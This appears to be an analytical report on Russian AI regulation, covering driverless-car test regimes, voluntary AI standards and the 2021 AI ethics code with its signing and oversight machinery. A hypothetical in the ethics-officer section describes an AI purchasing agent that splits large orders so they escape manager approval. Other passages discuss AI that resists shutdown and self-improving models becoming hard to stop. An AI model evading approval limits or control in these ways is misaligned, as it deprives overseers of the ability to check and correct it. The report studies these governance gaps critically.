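The 2020 regulation concept described Russian transport law as generally forbidding or severely limiting vehicles that run without a person. In March 2022 the government approved an experimental legal regime for a Yandex company that tests driverless cars on public roads. In parts of Moscow, Innopolis and the Sirius federal territory, a test driver must sit in the driver's seat or the front passenger seat. In Innopolis and the Skolkovo innovation centre, the car may also travel empty while a human operator sets its route and controls it remotely. A second regime, from October 2022, covers driverless lorries on motorways, including the M-11 between Moscow and St Petersburg.

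These arrangements give people different chances to prevent a crash. A driver behind the wheel can brake at once. The concept describes a test driver in the passenger seat as taking no active part in driving, so that person can help only if a brake or stop button is within reach. A remote operator depends on the connection. At 40 km/h a car covers 11 metres in a second, so even a one-second delay in the video link would make last-moment braking too late. Remote control is useful for moving a stuck car, but in an emergency the car has to stop itself.

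Passengers who get into a driverless test car after being told about the special rules count as having accepted them, but bystanders are only entitled to notice, such as a sign at the entrance to the test area. If an empty test car in Innopolis mistook a cyclist's trailer for a shadow and hit it, the cyclist, who never agreed to the experiment, could still claim compensation from the company. Russian civil law generally holds the owner of a vehicle liable even without fault. The insurer would pay up to the policy limit and the company would owe the rest, while the commission investigated the cause.

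The cause may lie with another firm, for example the supplier of the software that misread the camera image. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova argue that the law does not identify the liable person clearly enough when several specialists have built a system. This affects insurance too, because a liability policy can cover only the person who bears the liability. If a court held the supplier responsible and the policy named only the test company, the cyclist might have to seek compensation from a small firm with little money. The two lawyers also object that each programme sets its own insured events and sums, which they would rather see set in the law itself. And they want the rules to cover harm to the environment, such as a fuel spill into a river from a driverless tanker, because the new provisions on AI do not mention it.

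### Standards that nobody has to follow

Outside the regimes, general product safety law applies to developers, who can also consult a growing set of technical standards for AI. Technical Committee 164, founded in July 2019, writes these standards and represents Russia on the matching international committee. Slides from a meeting at Moscow State University (МГУ, 2024) report 43 full national standards and 33 preliminary ones (PNST). *AI regulation in Russia* (2024), by the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky, lists the standards that concern safety.

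PNST 776-2022 covers risk management, or how an organisation identifies what could go wrong, rates it and decides what to do. GOST 70462 deals with the robustness of neural networks, meaning whether they still work when conditions change, such as when snow partly covers the road signs a network has to read. PNST 836-2023 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working when they are needed. For example, a light barrier can cut the power to a press when a hand crosses it, regardless of what the AI running the press has calculated. According to Kaspersky, this standard applies to critical infrastructure and adds requirements based on a classification of risk.

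All of these are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Neznamov and colleagues report that Russia has no compulsory certification of AI, only a voluntary scheme that tests whether algorithms perform as advertised. The concept's drafters allowed compulsory certification only in exceptional cases, and only once the relevant standard existed.

The standards mainly address unreliable systems. Andrei Ignatyev, who gave the presentation at Moscow State University, sorted the threats from AI into harm to life, health and the environment, breaches of information security, violations of ethical norms, and products of uncertain quality. He attributed all four to systems that do not function correctly. On another slide, however, he gave a warning that was unusually direct for this field, saying that people could lose control over complex social and technical processes as they hand more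 functions to highly autonomous machines. The international committee had registered a project on human oversight of AI in August 2023, with publication planned for 2026, but it will be guidance that developers can ignore.

Functional safety offers some protection even against a system that resists control, if the protective device is independent of that system. The light barrier works because the AI cannot switch it off. Such a device is much harder to build for software that runs on many servers at once and can access the tools its operators would use to stop it.

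### Whether exemptions yield the right evidence

The case for experimenting first is that regulators learn from practice. Law No. 258-FZ lists improving general regulation among its purposes, and for finance the concept calls for a thorough assessment, including sandbox trials, before any new restriction. This approach is sensible for problems that occur often. In 2020, an official writing rules for driverless lorries would have had to guess how often a human needs to step in, but after a few thousand trips on the M-11 the official can look up the figure.

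A short trial will usually miss rare disasters. Suppose a fault kills someone once in ten million journeys. A regime with a million journeys has about a 90% chance of ending without a death. That clean record would show, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about three per million, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. The concept's own test weighs harm by its probability, but the experiment could not measure that probability for such a rare fault.

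Insurance has a similar weakness. The 2020 concept notes that insurers need statistics to set their prices, and none exist for types of accident that have not yet happened. A disaster can also cost more than the policy limit and the company's assets combined.

The law excludes high-risk activities from the regimes and lets the government stop an experiment when an unforeseen risk appears. These are real protections, but they have limits. Because of the exclusion, the regimes produce no evidence about the activities where evidence matters most, and stopping an experiment helps only if somebody notices the risk in time. Much of the information comes from the participants' own reports, and a business organisation helps to judge the results.

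It is also unclear how quickly evidence from the experiments leads to rules. In mid-2025, more than three years after the Yandex regime began, the general law on driverless vehicles was still a draft. *Перспективы развития экспериментального правового регулирования в сфере цифровых и технологических инноваций* (Ефремов, 2024) finds that Russia's rules on legal experiments are becoming more fragmented, which makes it harder to compare results.

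The most serious gap is that the regimes don't cover AI that needs no exemption. A company can join a regime only if existing rules prevent what it wants to do. Driverless cars qualify because traffic law assumes a driver, but hardly any rule prevents a company from releasing a general-purpose model that writes code and operates other software. Its developer has no reason to apply, so it never has to submit a risk assessment, buy the compulsory insurance or face the commission. If the model causes harm, the victim can rely only on ordinary civil law, and the drafters of the later AI law postponed the question of liability, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

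## What the 2021 AI ethics code says

A company can sign the AI ethics code even if it has no reason to join an experimental legal regime. The code covers every stage of an AI system's life cycle, from design to use, and includes a clause on strong AI.

Putin asked the AI community for a code in December 2020, and about 500 experts took part in writing it, according to HSE University, which helped draft it. *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Abramova, Milyaeva et al., 2021) describes a year of preparation and a search for compromise between the state, academia and business. Kommersant (2021) reports in a supplement on the code that Sberbank, Yandex and the software firm ABBYY already had their own ethical rules. The national code was an attempt to spread the practice.

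### Whom and what the code covers

The code is meant only for civilian AI and for ethical questions that the law leaves open. But clause 1.3 also commits signatories to obeying Russian law, and clause 2.6 to obeying the law on personal data and legally protected secrets, which everyone in Russia must do anyway.

Some of the gaps from 2021 remain. The AI law's drafters postponed rules on liability, copyright and training with protected data, www1.ru reported in June 2026. The code's clause on responsibility therefore remains relevant.

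The code addresses "AI actors", its term for anyone involved in an AI system's life cycle. These include developers, data suppliers, testers, manufacturers, operators and customers, as well as the officials who write rules and standards for AI. Foreigners are also actors if their systems run in Russia or affect people there. On paper, a ministry therefore has the same ethical duties as a start-up. The first of these, in clause 1.1, is to treat people's rights and freedoms as the highest value in developing AI.

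### Duties and recommendations

The code has six groups of principles, which have only moral force and vary in how strongly they are worded. In the Russian text, actors "must" (*dolzhny*) do some things and "should" (*sleduet*) do others. Many more are only "recommended" (*rekomenduetsya*), one is "welcome" (*privetstvuetsya*), and actors "may" (*mogut*) do a few others.

| Group | What must happen | What the drafters only advise or permit |
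|---|---|---|
| 1. People's interests and rights | Protect human autonomy (1.2); obey the law (1.3); check that algorithms do not discriminate on purpose (1.4) | Use tools that detect bias (1.4); assess and monitor risks; bring in outside reviewers (1.5) |
| 2. Responsibility in making and using AI | Match effort to risk (2.1); act responsibly (2.2); take precautions (2.3); do no deliberate harm (2.4); protect data and systems (2.6, 2.7); keep the use of strong AI under state control (2.9) | Develop a method of risk assessment (2.1); tell users that they are dealing with AI (2.5); certify products (2.8); cooperate on threats from strong AI (2.9) |
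| 3. Human responsibility | Leave moral choice and responsibility with people (3.2) | Supervise AI systems (3.1); settle who is responsible for each stage (3.2) |
| 4. Use for people's benefit | Use AI only for its stated purpose (4.1); encourage safe and ethical AI (4.2) | |
| 5. Development above competition | | Compare systems fairly (5.1); keep up professional skills (5.2); cooperate with other developers (5.3) |
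| 6. Openness about AI | | Give users reliable information (6.1); raise public trust and awareness (6.2) |

Most of the code's duties describe an attitude or repeat the law. Nearly all the activities that would produce evidence of danger, such as assessing risks, monitoring them and informing users of possible harm, are only recommended. An exception is clause 2.7, which requires actors to give their systems the "maximum possible" protection from unauthorised interference by outsiders. The code uses a weaker verb for human supervision and a still weaker one for preventing threats from strong AI, so its wording is firmer on outside interference than on dangers from the system itself.

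AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), the English translation from the time of the signing, partly obscures these differences because it often uses "should" for both *dolzhny* and *sleduet*. It also states that actors "should" monitor risks over the long term, which the Russian text only recommends.

### Assessing and preventing harm

Clause 1.5 recommends that actors assess how an AI system could affect people, society, the state and human rights at different stages of its life, beginning with the data. It also advises them to monitor these risks over the long term and to allow for the complexity of the system's behaviour, including how processes depend on one another. This is sensible, because a model that works well alone can fail once another program starts acting on its output, and a single test before release would miss that.

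The code encourages a review of critical uses "in special cases" by a neutral third party or an authorised official body. This review is optional, although Ruslan Ibragimov, who helped draft the code for HSE University, said that it "prescribes the need for an independent assessment" of risks. The review must not harm the system's performance or information security, or the developer's intellectual property and trade secrets. A reviewer usually needs access to the model and some of its training data, and a developer could call both trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement would solve this, but the developer is free to refuse one.

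Later documents for particular sectors can be stricter. A code for AI in education, still a draft in November 2025, proposes a set procedure for qualified assessment of whether AI in schools and universities is useful, effective and ethically acceptable.

Clause 2.1 requires actors to put effort into ethical questions in proportion to the risk. They must consider possible risks as well as known ones, and both the probability and the scale of a threat, in the short and long term. Of the clauses on risk, this one fits catastrophic risk best. Suppose a chatbot gives thousands of travellers the wrong departure time every year, while a protein-design model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of helping to cause an outbreak that kills a million people. The protein-design model will almost certainly not contribute to such an outbreak in a given year, but its expected toll is 100 deaths a year,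 so its developer should make far more effort than the chatbot's.

A probability such as one in 10,000 is difficult to estimate, and clause 2.1 gives no method for doing so. It also sets no level of risk at which a developer should stop. The clause recommends that someone develop a method, and AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, the code's official website, lists a working group with that task. Without an agreed method, a developer can choose its own figure, and one that considers an outbreak impossible need make no extra effort.

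Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, argued at the signing forum that people should also count the risk of not using AI, since a machine could have prevented many mistakes. His point is fair for a hospital short of radiologists, but it could also justify releasing almost any AI system, and clause 2.1 does not include it.

Clause 2.3, on precaution, requires actors to prevent or limit "morally unacceptable" consequences for people or society that they can reasonably foresee. In environmental policy, the precautionary principle usually means acting before a danger is certain. This clause could work the same way, since a person can reasonably foresee something that is only likely. But experts disagree about whether and when strong AI would escape control, so a company that sides with the optimists can say it foresaw nothing unacceptable. Actors are to decide what is unacceptable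 by using the code's own provisions and bodies, which offer no test for it.

Clause 2.4 first forbids letting people use AI to harm life, health, property or the environment. It then rules out any use of AI systems "capable of purposefully causing harm", including their design, development and testing. Taken literally, this is the strictest rule in the code. A general-purpose agent that can write software and send emails is capable of purposeful harm if somebody asks for it, so its developer could not build it. Nor could a safety team test whether a model would attack a computer network, because that test needs a model able to do so. This is surely not the intended meaning, and the clause is probably aimed at systems built to do damage. But on that narrower reading it doesn't cover accidents and side effects, much like the 2020 concept's rule on deliberate harm.

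### Supervision and responsibility

Under clause 3.1, every AI system should have "comprehensive" human supervision, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. The examples are modest: recording people's important decisions, or keeping a log of what the system does, which helps investigators afterwards but does not prevent harm.

The same clause also calls for the ability to cancel or prevent an AI system's socially and legally significant decisions at any stage of its life cycle, where this is "reasonably applicable". The code gives no criteria for this, and in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, Ludmila Bogatyreva of the communications agency Polylog asked what they were. Some exception is reasonable, since nobody can approve each of the thousands of small corrections that a power-grid controller makes in a day. But work is usually automated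 because of its speed and scale, so the exception can most easily be claimed for the systems that are hardest to supervise.

Cancelling a decision also doesn't stop the system that made it. An operator may reverse one wrong payment while the software goes on making others. Under clause 2.5, users should be able to end their own conversation with an AI system, but the system keeps running for everyone else. China published an AI ethics code a month before Russia did, and according to the summary by Abramova and colleagues, it lets people suspend an AI system at any time. The Russian code has no equally plain provision for switching a system off.

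Under clause 3.2, AI actors must not give an AI system "responsible moral choice" or responsibility for the consequences of its decisions. A person must always answer for all consequences of the system's work. "Person" includes legal entities, so a company can satisfy the clause without naming an employee.

The ban on handing over moral choice is hard to apply to fast machines. If a driverless car has half a second to choose between hitting a pedestrian and swerving into oncoming traffic, nobody can step in to choose for it, so an engineer has to settle the matter in advance when setting the car's priorities. According to Kommersant, most speakers at the signing forum thought developers should keep AI out of situations where it would have to make a moral choice. This is much harder for systems that learn their behaviour from data, because the engineers may not know which priorities the system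 has learned.

Both clauses assume that somebody is still in charge, and neither helps a company that has already lost control of its AI system.

### A refused loan

A bank might train a model on past loans and let it reject applicants who seem unlikely to repay. Suppose the training data includes phone numbers by mistake. Krainov described this fault at the forum, saying that a model can infer a person's country or nationality from a phone number or name and that the developer may never notice. The bank's model could learn to mark down foreign numbers and refuse a loan to a nurse with a steady income who recently moved to Russia.

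Under clause 1.4 of the 2021 AI ethics code, a bank must check that its data and algorithms do not lead to *intentional* discrimination. If its software discriminates but nobody at the bank intended it to, the bank has still kept to the clause. Software that looks for unintended bias might find the fault, but the code only recommends using it.

Clause 1.4 also has an exception. If an actor openly declares that its system has different rules for different groups of users, those rules cannot count as discrimination, even if they depend on nationality, sex, age or political views. A medical model, for example, may need to treat men and women differently because their risk of a disease differs. But the exception requires only that the actor declare the rule, even if there is no good reason for it. The bank could publish a higher interest rate for foreigners and comply with this clause, although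 other Russian law might still forbid it.

This fits badly with Krainov's account of the drafting. He argued that a company should stop using an AI system that violates the rights of even a small group, however much everyone else benefits. He said the drafters added the protection of each individual to the code for this reason. Those words appear in the heading of the first group, but clause 1.4 does not require the bank to stop.

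The duty of precaution might apply to a bank whose model refuses people unfairly. If the bank tests the model and finds a pattern of unfair refusals, it can reasonably foresee more of them and has to prevent or limit them. A bank that never runs the test can argue that it did not foresee them. Since the assessment under clause 1.5 is voluntary, a bank that skips it may have fewer duties than one that carries it out.

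The code also recommends that the bank tell the nurse she is dealing with AI, because the decision matters to her life. The commission that oversees the code believes this recommendation should not apply everywhere. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025), which is also advisory, similarly recommends that financial firms tell clients when they are dealing with AI and let them refuse.

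Clause 3.1 says that a human should be able to cancel the refusal, where reasonably applicable, but it gives the nurse no right to ask for this. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia thinks about accountability mechanism for AI mistakes* reports that Andrei Turchak, then first deputy speaker of the upper house of parliament, wanted AI decisions about citizens to be open to dispute. AI Alliance Russia's *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), a guide published by the code's commission, includes the question of whether people should always have this right.

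Under clause 3.2, a person or company must answer for the result, so the bank cannot blame the model. If the bank bought the model from a start-up, the code advises the two to settle which of them is responsible for what, though they may not agree. At the forum, Yakov Somov, the director of the education company Lektorium, argued that start-ups should "ignore ethics" and look for profit, leaving the ethical questions to the state and large corporations. Andzhei Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft replied that a company buying a product needs to be sure that it will do no harm. The code supports Arshavsky's position, since it counts developers of any size as actors.

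### Clause 2.9: self-improvement and strong AI

Clause 2.9, titled "Control of the recursive self-improvement" of AI systems, recommends that actors cooperate in finding and checking information about ways of creating universal, or "strong", AI, and in preventing the threats such systems may pose. It also places the use of strong AI technologies under state control.

Neither sentence mentions self-improvement. The drafters may have expected strong AI to arise from it, but one can exist without the other. A coding model that finds better ways to train its successor is part of a cycle of self-improvement even if it can do little besides programming, so the title covers it but the text does not. A company could also reach strong AI with human researchers making every improvement, and only the text would cover that case.

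The code takes its definitions from existing laws, standards and strategic documents, so "strong AI" has the same meaning as in the national strategy. Nobody can measure such humanlike ability directly. The code does not define recursive self-improvement, although the strategy promotes something close to it. CSET's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* lists "automatic machine learning" among the methods for creating strong AI. This usually means software that designs or adjusts other models, which is one component of a self-improving system.

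Imagine that a Russian company lets its best model rewrite part of the company's training software. The next model, trained with the new software, does the same job better and in half the time. The engineers wonder whether to continue. Clause 2.9 does not help them much, because it leaves these matters open:

- the level of ability, or the rate of improvement, at which the clause begins to apply;
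- the tests that would show whether the model has reached it;
- any duty to pause, or to keep the model away from its own training software;
- any duty to report what happened, and the authority that should receive the report;
- what "control of the state" involves, which could be anything from a register to a licence or outright ownership.

Other clauses fill a little of this gap. Clause 2.1 requires the engineers' effort to match the risk, and they must take precautions if they foresee unacceptable consequences. But the company judges the risk and the consequences itself, and it has a commercial interest in continuing.

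State control may also come too late, because it applies to the *use* of strong AI. Clause 2.4 specifies that use includes design, development and testing, but clause 2.9 does not repeat this and uses a different Russian word (*primenenie*, "application"). A company could argue that a model still in its laboratory is not yet in use. This is a serious gap for self-improvement, since the whole process could take place in the laboratory. After several rounds, a model might already be hard to stop by the time anyone outside the company hears of it.

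One can read the clause as a safety measure. Nobody knew how to build strong AI in 2021, and developers who share what they know are more likely to notice a dangerous approach early. State control also fits this reading, because a government can inspect companies and order them to stop, while a company cannot do that to its competitors. At the signing forum, some speakers wanted to start preparing at once. Alexander Osadchuk, the acting head of the Defence Ministry's main research directorate, warned that technologies were "beginning to teach themselves". He argued that Russia must not miss the moment when strong AI appears, and that it needed "guaranteed control" over its development.

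But the clause can equally be read as a claim of authority. It doesn't state the purpose of state control or limit it, and nothing requires the state to keep strong AI safe once it has control. The strategy had already ordered research towards strong AI to advance Russian leadership, and a government that wants such a system has reasons to control it besides preventing an accident, such as deciding who gets access or reserving the system for itself. If the government moved the system to the military, the code would no longer apply, including its clauses on supervision and responsibility.

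The wording supports this second reading, because the text recommends preventing threats but uses "must" only for state control. The title and the mention of threats support the first. The two aims are compatible, since an official can fear an uncontrolled machine and still want the state to own it, as Osadchuk's remark shows.

The published drafting history does little to explain the clause on strong AI. Strong AI does not appear in AI Alliance Russia's accounts of the public discussions before the signing, or in its statement on the day, which lists the code's main principles. Participants at the forum did discuss it at length. Kirill Kaem of the Skolkovo Foundation expected strong AI to take at least 15 years, Igor Pivovarov of MIPT several decades, and Anna Serebryanikova, the president of the Big Data Association, seven to ten years. The drafters may have found a vague clause easier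 to agree on than a precise one because forecasts varied so widely.

Sergei Izrailit, also of Skolkovo, said that if people could build a truly intelligent machine now, they would be unable to explain to it what is good and bad. Better wording in the code would not solve this problem. The code is for developers, and interpreting it takes a lot of common sense. Izrailit wanted more specific provisions. One proposal at the forum was to write law in a form algorithms can read, but this would help only if the machine also had a reason to obey it.

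When ITMO University joined the code, its representative, Daria Kozlova, said that the university "works on strong AI" able to solve complex creative tasks. If ITMO was using the term in the strategy's sense, clause 2.9 should have applied to it from the day it joined. More likely, it was using the term loosely, which would make the clause even harder to apply.

There is little sign that anyone has used the clause since. The 42 questions in the commission's White Paper cover topics such as driverless cars, bias, job losses, exam cheating and emotional attachment to chatbots, but none is about strong AI, self-improvement or loss of control. The commission chose the questions partly from surveys and from what developers and users had raised, so the list may reflect people's worries more than the commission's own view of the dangers. The code's website lists working groups on risk assessment,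 good practice, how well signatories apply the code, medicine, education, justice and journalism. No group is dedicated to strong AI, although the risk assessment group could take it up.

AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* (2023), an English edition for international signatories, kept the clause but changed "strong" AI to "general" AI. It still places the use of such AI under "the control of the state", but does not specify which state. If a company in one country runs a model in data centres in another, for customers in a third, all three governments could claim that control.

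### Development and national priorities

Under clause 4.2, actors must encourage the development and use of safe and ethical AI, "taking into account national priorities". This wording is stronger than the wording on assessing AI's risks, which the code only recommends. The difference is less stark than it seems because the duty covers only safe and ethical AI. But the clause does not specify what a developer should do if a national priority, such as replacing a foreign product quickly, leaves too little time to make the new one safe.

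The fifth group has the heading "Interests of developing AI technologies above the interests of competition". This could be good for safety, because rivals under pressure to release first have less time for testing. Clause 5.3 also recommends that developers tell each other about critical vulnerabilities so that these do not spread. But most of the clause is about building more AI. It advises developers to share data, make their systems compatible, attract Russian private investors, take part in the work of Russian research centres and help create a "national school" of AI development with its own libraries, tools and frameworks. This advice follows the strategy's aim of technological sovereignty.

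The 2023 edition for foreign signatories omits much of this. It drops "national priorities" from clause 4.2 and from clause 2.1, where they had been part of forecasting the effects of important decisions. The "national school" became an "international school", and the investors no longer have to be Russian. The rules on harm and supervision hardly changed. The national aims were evidently easy to separate from the ethics, which suggests that the drafters had added them to suit Russian policy.

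The final code differs in two more ways from the earlier list of principles that Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank gave when he presented the draft. His list included maximum openness about AI's "successes and failures in application", according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber*. The final heading of the sixth group mentions capabilities and risks but not failures, which is a loss because developers learn a great deal from each other's accidents. On the other hand, Neznamov's list called for introducing AI "immediately" wherever it would benefit people, and the final text drops that word and adds that actors should use AI as intended.

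### Criticism and replies

Some critics wanted legal rules rather than recommendations. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova told a round table in September 2021 that the code alone would not settle the problem and that its principles should develop into legal norms. Neznamov replied that common approaches to regulation were becoming more important, but that ethical recommendations could themselves do much to help AI develop, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021). On the day of the signing, Yury Zhdanov, who heads the Russian section of the International Police Association, called the code a first step and asked for a state regulator, according to crimescience.ru (2021).

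Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told Kommersant that soft rules reduce the risk of mistakes where strict ones are not yet possible. He ruled out restrictions or a compulsory code, at least until the government sees "direct risks" of ethical violations. This position is reasonable for credit models, because unfair refusals are frequent and leave a trace in the data, and a bank can correct them. With strong AI, however, nobody might be able to correct the first clear violation. The government would also have trouble seeing the risks in time, because the code does not oblige anyone to report them.

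Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, doubts that principles alone change what developers do, because employers press them to cut costs and raise profits, and many follow the letter of a code like a checklist. The Russian code itself recommends drawing up checklists. But she thinks it is too early to write AI principles into statute. She would rather put them into technical standards, certify products against those standards, and penalise anyone who breaches them. This would work better for bias in a credit model than for clause 2.9, because compliance with a standard has to be measurable.

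Another objection is that "ethics" serves the state. The Moscow Times' *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence for Dictators* (2024), an opinion piece, notes that Putin used the word repeatedly in a speech where he also called for the code to be updated. It argues that he wants models that conform to the Kremlin's will because models trained in the West could threaten his rule. The 2021 text is weak evidence for this, since it has no clause on political content and its first principle puts individual rights above everything else. But under the code, actors should also preserve "moral, spiritual and cultural values" and the traditions of peoples, and officials could use these broad terms to justify controls on what a model may write.

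## How the ethics code is joined and applied

About two dozen companies and institutions signed the code in Moscow on 26 October 2021, at a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko attended, according to the International Police Association's *Yury Zhdanov supported the signing of the Code of Ethics* (2021). RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021) lists Sberbank, Yandex, VK, MTS, Gazprom Neft, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the Russian Direct Investment Fund, Skoltech and MIPT among the first signatories. At least a hundred AI companies were supposed to follow by the end of the year, but the total was only about 30 after eight more organisations joined at the AI Journey conference soon afterwards.

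### Who has signed

The AI Alliance's announcements show slow growth until 2024 and then a jump:

| Date | Signatories | Foreign signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2021 | about two dozen | |
| September 2023 | more than 200 | |
| July 2024 | more than 380 | |
| 18 September 2024 | 820 | 27 |
| Late 2024 | 892 | 42 |
| Mid-2025 | more than 900 | more than 80 |
| Latest total on the code's website | 1,294 | |

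Most of the jump came on 18 September 2024, when 423 organisations joined at a technology congress, nearly all of them through RUSSOFT, which represents software companies, and an association of AI laboratories. AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) explains that such "associate" signatories only declare their adherence. They take no part in the work of the commission that oversees the code or in the network of ethics officers. After that day, about half of all signatories had this weaker status, and some may have joined without their management discussing it.

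The two public registers contain far fewer names than the total of 1,294. The Russian register had 453 entries in October 2025, and the foreign one had 84 in June 2025. Associates probably account for most of the difference.

Most entries in the Russian register are companies, although the register does not sort them by type. They range from Gazprom, Rosatom, Russian Railways and the bank VTB to two sole traders and software firms with a handful of staff. More than 50 entries are universities or other institutions of higher education. The public bodies include hospitals, research institutes, regional computing centres, the government's Analytical Center, a planetarium and a puppet theatre in Volgograd. The code also addresses officials who write rules for AI, but no federal ministry is on the list.

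### How an organisation joins

Section 2 of the code sets up the machinery, and the commission's rules, in their second edition of May 2022, fill in the details:

1. The organisation sends a signed application to the AI Alliance, on paper, by email or through a website.
2. The commission votes on the application. It can also refer a doubtful candidate to its supervisory council or to a meeting of the ethics officers. Membership begins when the commission approves.
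3. The Alliance, which acts as the commission's secretariat, enters the new signatory in the public register within one working day.
4. The signatory appoints an ethics officer, if possible on joining and otherwise within two months. It may also set up an internal ethics committee for disputed questions.
5. The officers meet about once a year. They elect the commission's members and chair for two-year terms, with no limit on re-election.
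6. The commission meets at least once a quarter, asks signatories for information and writes a yearly report on how they apply the code.

The yearly report goes to the supervisory council, which is meant to include officials, companies, experts and religious representatives. The rules do not require anyone to publish the report.

The code contains no penalty, no procedure for expulsion and no way to complain. The commission's rules, however, make a breach of the code a ground for removal from the register. The commission would propose the removal to the supervisory council. The code's website now has a form on which anyone can report unethical use of AI. The news list on the site includes dozens of signings but no expulsion.

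A company that lost its place on the register would suffer mainly in reputation. It could also lose money, because under the Russian text adherence "may be taken into account" when the state grants support and when AI actors deal with each other. For example, a hospital choosing between two suppliers of diagnostic software could prefer the one on the register. Because the text says "may", neither the state nor the hospital has to check.

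The commission's rules also exclude government bodies, parliament, the courts, supervisory agencies and the Bank of Russia from its remit. If a ministry used AI to refuse benefits and nobody could explain the refusals, the commission could not examine the case.

### What an ethics officer can do

In October 2023 the Alliance published templates that signatories can adapt for their own officers and committees. Under the officer template, the company appoints the officer, receives a report from them at least once a year and can dismiss them early. The officer trains staff, monitors compliance at every stage from design to operation, and runs a channel for reporting breaches.

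Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to order stock, and a manager has to approve any order above a certain sum. The ethics officer learns that the agent has started splitting large orders into small ones that need no approval. This is a minor loss of human control, and an early sign of a problem that could become worse in a more capable system.

The officer would first ask the developers for the agent's training and test records. The template gives officers a right to information from other departments, but not to commercial secrets, so the developers could refuse. The officer could then send management a written assessment and recommend switching the agent off, but management could choose not to act.

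An internal committee would have more power. Under the template for committees, it can order an expert assessment of an AI product's risks, and its decisions bind all employees. But its members are all employees, and the committee answers to management. The chair can veto a decision by stopping the discussion at any stage or cancelling the result of a vote. A chair who wanted to protect sales could keep the agent running even if every other member objected.

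The officer could also report the retailer to the national commission, but could be disciplined for it, because the template calls it only "desirable" for the officer's contract to rule out disciplinary action over such a report. A note in the same template tells officers to act if their company knowingly breaks the code, and refers them to clause 4.1.7, which does not exist. The nearest match, clause 4.7, tells officers who cannot do their job to notify the company and the commission and step down.

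The commission could then request information and, if it found a breach, propose removing the retailer from the list of signatories. It has no power to stop the agent. Under its rules, the commission asks a company to replace its ethics officer if the company repeatedly fails to answer questions without good reason. This remedy makes little sense if the officer was the one who reported the problem.

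### Who sits on the commission

The officers re-elected Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank as chair in July 2024. The commission's executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, also works at Sberbank. The website lists more than 20 members, including people from Yandex, MTS, the mobile operator VimpelCom, smaller software and medical firms, several universities and the bar association. The Alliance's first deputy director is also a member. Judging by the employers listed, no member represents a consumer group, a patients' organisation or a trade union.

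The commission's rules call for a balance between commercial members and scientific and public ones, so companies do not fully control it. The academics include philosophers and lawyers with no product to sell. However, most of their universities have signed the code, and some develop AI.

One working group is responsible for setting compliance criteria and judging how well signatories meet them. Its members come from Sberbank, the Skolkovo Foundation, MIPT, Bauman Moscow State Technical University, the software firm Naumen and the Internet Development Institute, all signatories, so they would be judging their own employers as well as other organisations.

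Religious leaders have also recently gained a role. AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* describes a body of commission members and Orthodox, Muslim and Jewish representatives. The body takes questions from the public about the moral side of technology and aims for harmony between progress and society's "spiritual foundations".

### One question from start to finish

The commission mainly issues opinions on general questions. It has published recommendations on algorithms in digital services, the transparency of AI and digital imitations of people. The best-documented example concerns driverless cars and the "trolley problem", a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it would kill only one.

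A working group led by Elena Suragina of MTS and Alexander Krainov of Yandex considered whether developers may build choices about whom to harm into an AI system, and drafted an answer for driverless cars. The signatories voted on the draft and sent it back for more detailed study, according to AI Alliance's *The Trolley Problem* (2023), and the Alliance asked specialists in driverless vehicles to help.

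The White Paper of 2024 gave the final answer. It holds that all lives are equally valuable, so the dilemma does not arise in programming. Developers should make the car obey traffic rules and cause the least harm. They should limit its speed according to weather, visibility and road surface, so that emergencies become rare. The car may break a traffic rule if absolutely necessary to avoid a collision. Developers must not build in any ethical assessment of whom to harm.

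The advice on speed and visibility is useful, since a car that slows down in fog will face fewer hard choices. But the answer contradicts itself about the choices that remain. If a lorry swerves in front of a driverless car with two passengers, the car can brake and still hit the lorry, or steer onto the pavement and hit a pedestrian. To cause the least harm, the software has to compare the danger to the passengers with the danger to the pedestrian, which is an ethical assessment. A developer therefore cannot follow both instructions. Calling all lives equal also does not settle whether two lives count for more than one.

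The White Paper gives a fair account of the different conclusions that experts in other countries had reached. A French ethics committee proposed that a car in this position choose at random, so that nobody decides in advance who will be hurt. A German commission wanted cars designed to prevent such situations, which is closest to the Russian answer.

The White Paper quotes four practitioners on the question, from Yandex, the Chinese company Baidu, the Russian firm Cognitive Pilot and Innopolis University. They know the technology better than most philosophers do, but three of them worked for companies developing driverless vehicles. Yandex was already testing its cars on public roads while one of its employees helped lead the drafting. Such companies benefit from an answer that removes the dilemma, because they then don't have to publish how their cars rank different collisions.

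This case led to advice for a whole industry but did not test whether any particular company had broken the code. No complaint against a named signatory has had a comparable public outcome.

### The White Paper and other guidance

More than 80 experts worked on the White Paper, according to an AI Alliance presentation. Neznamov compiled it, Krainov was its scientific editor, and the two other editors work at Sberbank. The first ten questions were chosen partly on the basis of a Sberbank survey on trust in generative AI. The entry on each gives a short answer and practical recommendations, then reasons, foreign research and specialists' comments. The editors call the book a starting point for discussion and invite readers to disagree.

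Some of the advice is specific enough to use. For example, a company needs a living person's explicit consent before it digitally imitates their face, voice or manner. For a dead person it needs the relatives' consent, but relatives and friends may make an imitation for their own use even if the person never agreed to it. A broadcast must make clear throughout that the figure is artificial. The commission's members worried about the psychological effect on mourners and voted to bring in psychologists, though that option won with only 43% of the votes.

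Two contributors, one of them a member of the commission, work at ITMO University's Center for Strong Artificial Intelligence in Industry. So the commission had people who could have written about strong AI, but none of the 42 questions deals with it.

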